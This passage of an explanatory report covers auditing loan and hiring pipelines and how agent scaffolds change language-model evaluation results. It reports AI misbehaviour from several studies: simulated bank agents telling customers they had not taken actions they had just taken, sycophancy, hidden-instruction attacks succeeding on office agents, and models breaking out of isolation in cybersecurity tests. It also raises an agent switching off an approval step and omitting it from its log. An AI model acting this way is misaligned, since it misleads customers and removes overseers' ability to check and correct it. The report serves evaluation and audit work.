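The auditor writes matched applications, pairs of test cases that differ in one respect, and runs them through a copy of the pipeline that can't send letters or order credit reports. Two applicants who differ only in age get the same result. In another pair, one applicant has a debt that the bank wrote off eleven years ago. Under the written policy both should reach the scoring model, but the bank applies a rule that refuses the one with the debt. Older people have had more years to acquire an old debt, so the rule affects them more even though it never uses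 their age. The auditor could easily have missed this by testing only pairs that differed in age.

The auditor then replays real cases, changing only the look-back period, which is reset to 24 months. Of the 1,300 people the rules refused, 500 now pass. These 500 still go through scoring and any review, with new reviewers for the borderline files, and 400 are approved, 210 of them aged 62 or over. Approval rates become 75 percent for younger applicants and 74 percent for older ones, so the original look-back period caused nearly the whole gap. The auditor can test a different cut-off the same way, using the stored scores.

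Overrides need a separate review, because rerunning the software doesn't test the staff. The auditor counts how often each reviewer refuses people the software recommended and approves people it would have refused, then breaks both figures down by group. Suppose one reviewer overturns 8 percent of recommended approvals and a colleague overturns 24 percent. Differences between applicants are unlikely to explain the gap if the bank assigns files at random and each reviewer has handled several hundred, but they may explain all of it if the colleague gets the hardest files. The auditor can settle this by having other staff review a sample of both reviewers' files without seeing the original decisions.

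### Missing data and unknown causes

Companies may refuse to share what an auditor needs. In Barcelona, the vendor kept its matching method from both the auditor and the agency that used the software. Local Law 144 does not specify how an auditor should gain access to an algorithm or what evidence to collect, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Upstart cooperated, but safeguards for its confidential data made the work much slower than an internal test.

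Secrecy about the model hinders an end-to-end audit less than it hinders a model audit. An auditor can count outcomes at each stage and submit matched applications without source code, and the bank can run the replays itself while the auditor watches. But the auditor has to choose the cases, since a company that picks its own can leave out unfavorable ones. New York's regulator could use its legal powers to choose them, while a private auditor needs that right in the contract.

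Protected traits are harder to examine. Outside mortgages, US lenders usually have no record of an applicant's race, so Upstart's monitor used estimates based on surnames and geography. Someone with an estimated 50 percent chance of being Black and 50 percent chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. The estimates for American Indian and multiracial applicants were too unreliable to use.

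If some records are blank, an auditor can at least calculate how much the blanks could matter. Suppose an employer selects 90 of the 200 candidates known to belong to a group, or 45 percent, and 50 percent of the most successful group. The ratio is 0.90. Another 50 candidates did not state their group, and all of them might belong to this one:

lowest possible rate = 90 / (200 + 50) = 36 percent

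highest possible rate = (90 + 50) / (200 + 50) = 56 percent

The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the New York City audits, 83 percent of which lacked race or sex data for some candidates. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios would have been below 0.8. If the candidates with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

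An auditor can find some faults without knowing anyone's demographic traits. For example, the matched pair with the old debt would expose the mistyped rule even if the bank had no record of age, race or sex.

An end-to-end audit can also find a harm without finding its cause, as happened in Barcelona. The mix of candidates, the software and the staff could each have contributed to the gaps in shortlisting. The software let staff filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, which search terms they used, whom each search left out or why staff shortlisted particular candidates. The data also lacked qualifications and experience, so differences between candidates may account for some of the gaps.

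With better logs, the auditor could have replayed the searches or calculated how much each component contributed to the gap. The agency could still run a trial in which two staff members shortlist candidates for the same vacancies, one of them with names, sexes and ages hidden. If the gap disappeared from the shortlists made without those details, staff judgment would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the auditor would examine the search results and the vacancies.

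An auditor can first count outcomes across the whole pipeline to find the stage where a gap in outcomes appears, then test that stage as closely as the monitor tested Upstart's model.

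## What model evaluations measure

In a model evaluation, testers score a language model on a fixed set of tasks and publish the score next to the model's name. The evaluation uses none of the rules or applicants from Carol Dietz's bank. An audit of the bank would instead start from decisions the bank has already made.

To get that number, the testers also have to choose a prompt, a scaffold, settings such as the maximum input length, and a method for deciding which answers count as correct. If Dietz's bank picks the model with the best published score for reading documents, then adds its own prompt and code for selecting pages, it is running a combination that nobody has tested.

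*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expresses a score as B(M, H), where M is the model and H is the harness, or scaffold. Public leaderboards usually give scores for a single harness and rarely disclose which one.

Question format and scoring can matter as much as the scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions in multiple-choice form, where a program read the chosen letter, and in open-ended form, where another language model judged the answer. One set of questions tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted it in 42.1 percent of multiple-choice answers and 75.0 percent of open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 went from 57.1 to 60.0 percent. GPT-5.2 ranked first on the multiple-choice questions, and Opus ranked first on the open-ended ones.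 Because the format and the scoring changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

### A simulated bank with five scaffolds

The most relevant experiment for banks is in *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, November 2026), where four language models acted as customer service agents for a fictional retail bank. The agents had six lookup tools, 13 tools for taking actions such as refunding a fee or making a transfer, and a 40-section manual, much of which paraphrases EU law. One rule in the manual lets customers withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days.

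Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, wrote 39 situations, each in two wordings and both with and without pressure from an impatient customer, making 156 cases. In every case the customer sent a scripted second message, which asked for an exception if the right response was to refuse.

Each model handled every case under five scaffolds:

- **Pipeline:** Software ran all the lookups first, and the model returned a list of actions and a message to the customer.
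- **Tool loop:** The model had the whole manual in its prompt and chose one lookup or action at a time.
- **Policy search:** This was the same loop, but the model had to search the manual and received only the two best-matching sections.
- **Long memory:** This was the tool loop with 80 harmless entries of customer history added to the prompt.
- **Reviewer:** This was the tool loop, but a second copy of the same model had to approve every action and message.

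A program scored each of the 3,120 episodes using the log of executed actions and the messages sent. An episode was correct if the agent did everything the manual required and nothing it forbade. The table shows the percentage of correct episodes.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 91.7 | 88.5 | 93.6 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
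| Tool loop | 89.7 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Policy search | 82.1 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 87.3 |
| Long memory | 88.5 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Reviewer | 93.6 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| Best minus worst | 11.5 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

The choice of scaffold made little difference on average, but Qwen ranked first of the four models with a reviewer and last with policy search, where it got 18 more of the 156 cases wrong. That drop of 11.5 percentage points is larger than the widest gap between any two models under the same scaffold, which was 7.7 points.

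Huyut's direct test of whether scaffolds affect some models more than others was inconclusive (p = 0.07), although the table seems to show that they do. If scaffolds affected all four models equally, chance alone would produce differences this large about 7 times in 100. The evidence that scaffolds affected Qwen is much stronger (p < 0.001), but the 11.5-point gap is between the best and worst of five results, so it probably overstates the true effect.

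#### What the reviewer fixed

The reviewer cut forbidden actions and messages from about 60 of 624 episodes (9.6 percent) with the plain tool loop to about 40 (6.4 percent). Failures to take a required action stayed at about 1.5 percent, although Huyut had predicted that the reviewer would also block legitimate requests. The system used about 1.8 times as much input text with the reviewer as without it.

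The reviewer did not help with the 14-day withdrawal rule. Customers gave calendar dates, so the agent had to count the days, and it handled only 67 to 71 percent of these cases correctly, whichever scaffold it used. The reviewer was the same model and probably made the same counting mistakes. But it raised the share of correct cases from 69 to 88 percent for a 13-month limit on refunding unauthorized payments. Huyut recommends having ordinary code calculate dates and cumulative limits, which would prevent these errors without a better model.

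#### Customers told the opposite

In 26 percent of the 287 episodes with a violation, the agent told the customer that it had not taken an action it had just taken. Typically, it canceled a loan after the deadline. When the customer then asked for an exception, it replied that the deadline had passed and it could not cancel.

This happened most often in the pipeline scaffold, where the model wrote its list of actions before its message. In several cases it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, after it had listed the cancellation. Having the model do the calculation first might prevent some of these errors.

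The 26 percent figure is approximate. Two language models identified the denials, with a human check on 100 episodes, and the scripted request for an exception may have made denials more likely. Anyone who scored these episodes by reading the conversation would have recorded them as correct refusals. Banks often check customer service by sampling transcripts, so they could make the same mistake.

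Huyut tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a bank can run them on its own computers. The models were of moderate size, and Huyut turned off their ability to reason before answering. Stronger models may count days correctly and respond differently to the scaffolds. The manual is stricter than the law in places, so a violation in the experiment is not always illegal.

### A larger study with a smaller average effect

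Gringras ran a much larger preregistered study, with hypotheses and methods recorded in advance. Six leading models from February 2026 answered questions that test for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. They answered both directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers.

In the first scaffold, the model reasoned in steps and could use simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticized the answer, and the first copy could revise it. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, sent them to separate copies of the model and combined the results. The models gave safe answers 75.9 percent of the time when asked directly, 75.1 percent under the first scaffold, 75.0 percent under the second and 68.6 percent under map-reduce. The declines under the first two scaffolds fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen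 in advance as too small to matter in practice.

Map-reduce did worse largely because it changed the questions. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies working on the parts didn't receive them. Restoring the options on a sample of questions recovered 40 to 91 percent of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4. A bank could cause a similar problem by splitting an application among agents and giving the one that checks income the bank statements but not the policy on what counts as income.

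Overall, the type of scaffold explained 0.5 percent of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent.

### How a small average hides large effects

A figure like 0.5 percent is easy to misread. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so single answers vary a great deal whatever the scaffold. If 73.7 percent of all answers are safe, the variance of a single answer is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The variance among the four average rates above is about 0.00086:

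share explained by scaffold ≈ 0.00086 / 0.194 ≈ 0.4 percent

This rough calculation is close to the published figure. But the same four averages include a scaffold that produces one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions, which a company would want to know.

Averages across models hide more. These are the percentages of answers that resisted sycophancy in Gringras's study, for the five models with usable data.

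| Model | Asked directly | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The average change is close to zero because Opus's loss and Llama's gain cancel out. A company that uses Opus would learn almost nothing useful from the bottom row.

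Effects can also cancel out across questions. The critic scaffold looked harmless on average, but on one kind of bias question, where the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. The critic seems to have made models too ready to reply that the passage lacked the answer. A reviewer could therefore make a document reader overcautious, even though Huyut's reviewer did not.

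Individual results can change even when a test's average does not. On a separate set of factual questions, map-reduce lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, but 30.9 percent of the answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse. Similarly, a bank could change its scaffold and still approve 700 of the same 1,000 applicants, even if 100 people lost their approval and 100 others gained one.

Both studies found small average differences between most scaffolds. Huyut's results suggested that scaffolds affect models differently, and Gringras had enough data to show it. However, much of that evidence comes from map-reduce on multiple-choice questions, which are unlike the work of a bank's agent. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without Opus in the data, the average loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

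### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

On long tasks, the scaffold can strongly affect how much a model gets done. Zhang and colleagues collected results from coding tests in which only the scaffold changed.

| Test | Model | Change of scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard scaffold to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent to xAI's own | 58.6% to 72–75% |
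| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Agent to HAL Generalist | 68% to 34% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | Scaffold before and after automated improvement | 69.7% to 77.0% |

On the first test, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other when they all used the standard scaffold. Changing the scaffold for one of them changed its score by about twice that much.

Zhang and colleagues then ran their own test with three models, three scaffolds and 100 coding tasks. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. A high ratio was likely because they had picked models with similar scores and scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate, and they don't present the ratio as universal. They also report that the ranking of two models often reversed when the scaffold changed. With two runs of 100 tasks, many of those reversals could be due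 to chance, since the models were at most 5 points apart under any one scaffold.

*ACTBENCH* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when it tested whether hidden instructions could make office agents do something prohibited. Across 15 models in one scaffold, the attacks succeeded between 10.1 and 94.4 percent of the time. Across six scaffolds with one model, the range was 73.7 to 94.4 percent. Both ranges end at 94.4, which suggests that the scaffold comparison used the most vulnerable model. If so, a worse scaffold could have raised the success rate only slightly, because nearly every attack already succeeded.

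*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) supports that explanation. It tested 11 models with up to five scaffolds each on risky coding tasks and found that the scaffold mattered more for stronger models. Depending on the scaffold, one weak model caused harm on 89.4 to 97.7 percent of tasks, while the much stronger GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4 to 77.0 percent.

Whether the model or the scaffold matters more depends on how different the models and scaffolds in the comparison are. A bank runs one model in one scaffold, so it only needs to know how that combination behaves.

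### System cards and the EU code

Developers usually release a model with a system card or model card, which describes the tests they ran. According to Gringras, developers run the bias, truthfulness and refusal tests in these documents by calling the model directly. They do use scaffolds when testing for dangerous capabilities, a practice Anthropic adopted first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

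This difference exists because a test for dangerous capabilities should find the most a model could do in skilled hands, and a good scaffold helps it do more. Such a test is meant to estimate the worst case, not how a bank's customers will experience the model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar emphasis. The code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Its safety chapter is relevant only to developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the signatories recognize that this chapter covers models and not AI systems, and that a risk assessment should take account of the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as they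 can reasonably foresee it.

An appendix to the code more specifically requires test methods to match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the developer expects people to use it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Its examples of what developers can adapt include scaffolding, tools and prompts. The code therefore calls for tests in realistic configurations, but only to assess large-scale risks such as help with cyberattacks. A developer could comply fully without testing whether a bank's agent can correctly count a 14-day period.

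The timing of these evaluations doesn't suit a bank either. The Commission's code requires developers to assess a model fully before it goes on the market and again under certain conditions, with lighter tests in between. Developers choose when to run the lighter tests, for example when they add computing power or give more users access. They would not normally know that a bank had edited its prompt.

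Worst-case tests can also make a deployed product look more dangerous than it is. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity tests that lacked the safeguards of its public products. In a follow-up test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with a real product's scaffold and prompt. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) cite this figure in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* and caution that it applies only to that test.

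An agent like those in Huyut's experiment is largely outside the rules that could require a bank to test it. US model guidance excludes generative AI, and Huyut points out that a customer service agent isn't high-risk under the EU's AI Act, although a system that assesses creditworthiness is. The ordinary rules on how a bank treats its customers still apply, whether or not anyone has tested the agent.

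### Disclosing the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues want every published agent score to come with a "Harness Card". It would list the tools, the rules for selecting and compressing context, the checks on the model's output, the points where a person must approve an action, and other features of the scaffold. For comparisons between models, they recommend either giving every model the same scaffold or testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds.

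A card would help a buyer recognize a score that does not apply to its own setup. Suppose a vendor advertised a score of 93.6 percent for the Qwen model from Huyut's experiment. If the card showed that the test used a reviewer and a full manual in the prompt, a bank that planned to use policy search would know not to rely on that score. But it would still have to run its own test to find out that its score was closer to 82.1 percent.

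Gertler and colleagues propose a more detailed record because a scaffold can change after release and some agents can edit their own scaffolds. The record would cover what the developer shipped, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, every important change during the run and the configuration at the end. They find no law that requires this record, although several require related documentation. They think leaderboards and large buyers are most likely to require it.

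The proposal has three main costs:

- Vendors may regard their scaffolds as trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues would let them keep source code and private prompts out of the public version, as long as authorized auditors could check them.
- A record that someone maintains by hand soon goes out of date, so software should generate it from the actual configuration.
- An agent that can switch off an approval step might also be able to leave that change out of the record. The log has to be somewhere the agent can't write, and someone has to compare it with the system's actual state.

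For a bank, the most serious drawback of a hidden scaffold is that the vendor could change it without the bank noticing. The bank would then be relying on a test of a version it no longer uses.

### Retesting after a change

Huyut recommends that banks validate the model and scaffold as a pair. A bank should therefore retest when it changes either one. It should also retest when it changes the prompt, since a new prompt changes the model's input just as a new scaffold does. Anthropic has already promised such retesting for Claude Code's system prompt.

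A bank that tests only its own combination of model and scaffold needs a manageable amount of computing. Feng and colleagues tested 51 combinations in 86,496 trials, which took about 4,763 hours of running time. That averages about 1,700 trials and 93 hours per combination, and a bank could run many trials at once. Gringras rates the cost of checking whether instructions reach every part of a scaffold as low, and the cost of testing a scaffold like map-reduce as medium.

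Good test cases are hard to write. In Huyut's first pilot, every scaffold scored between 97.3 and 100 percent, because the manual was short and customers gave the number of days instead of dates. Differences between the scaffolds appeared only after Huyut made the cases more realistic. A bank with easy tests could rerun them after every edit and always get a reassuring result.

Small effects are also hard to detect. Across all four models, adding the reviewer removed violations in 24 cases and introduced them in 4. A bank testing one model on the same 156 cases might see about a quarter of that, or 6 improvements and 1 new violation. If the reviewer made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

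Because only seven cases would have changed, the bank doesn't need statistics to settle the matter. Someone could read all seven conversations alongside their action logs in an hour. If the new violation turned out to be a loan canceled on day 15, the bank could move the date calculation into ordinary code before releasing the change.
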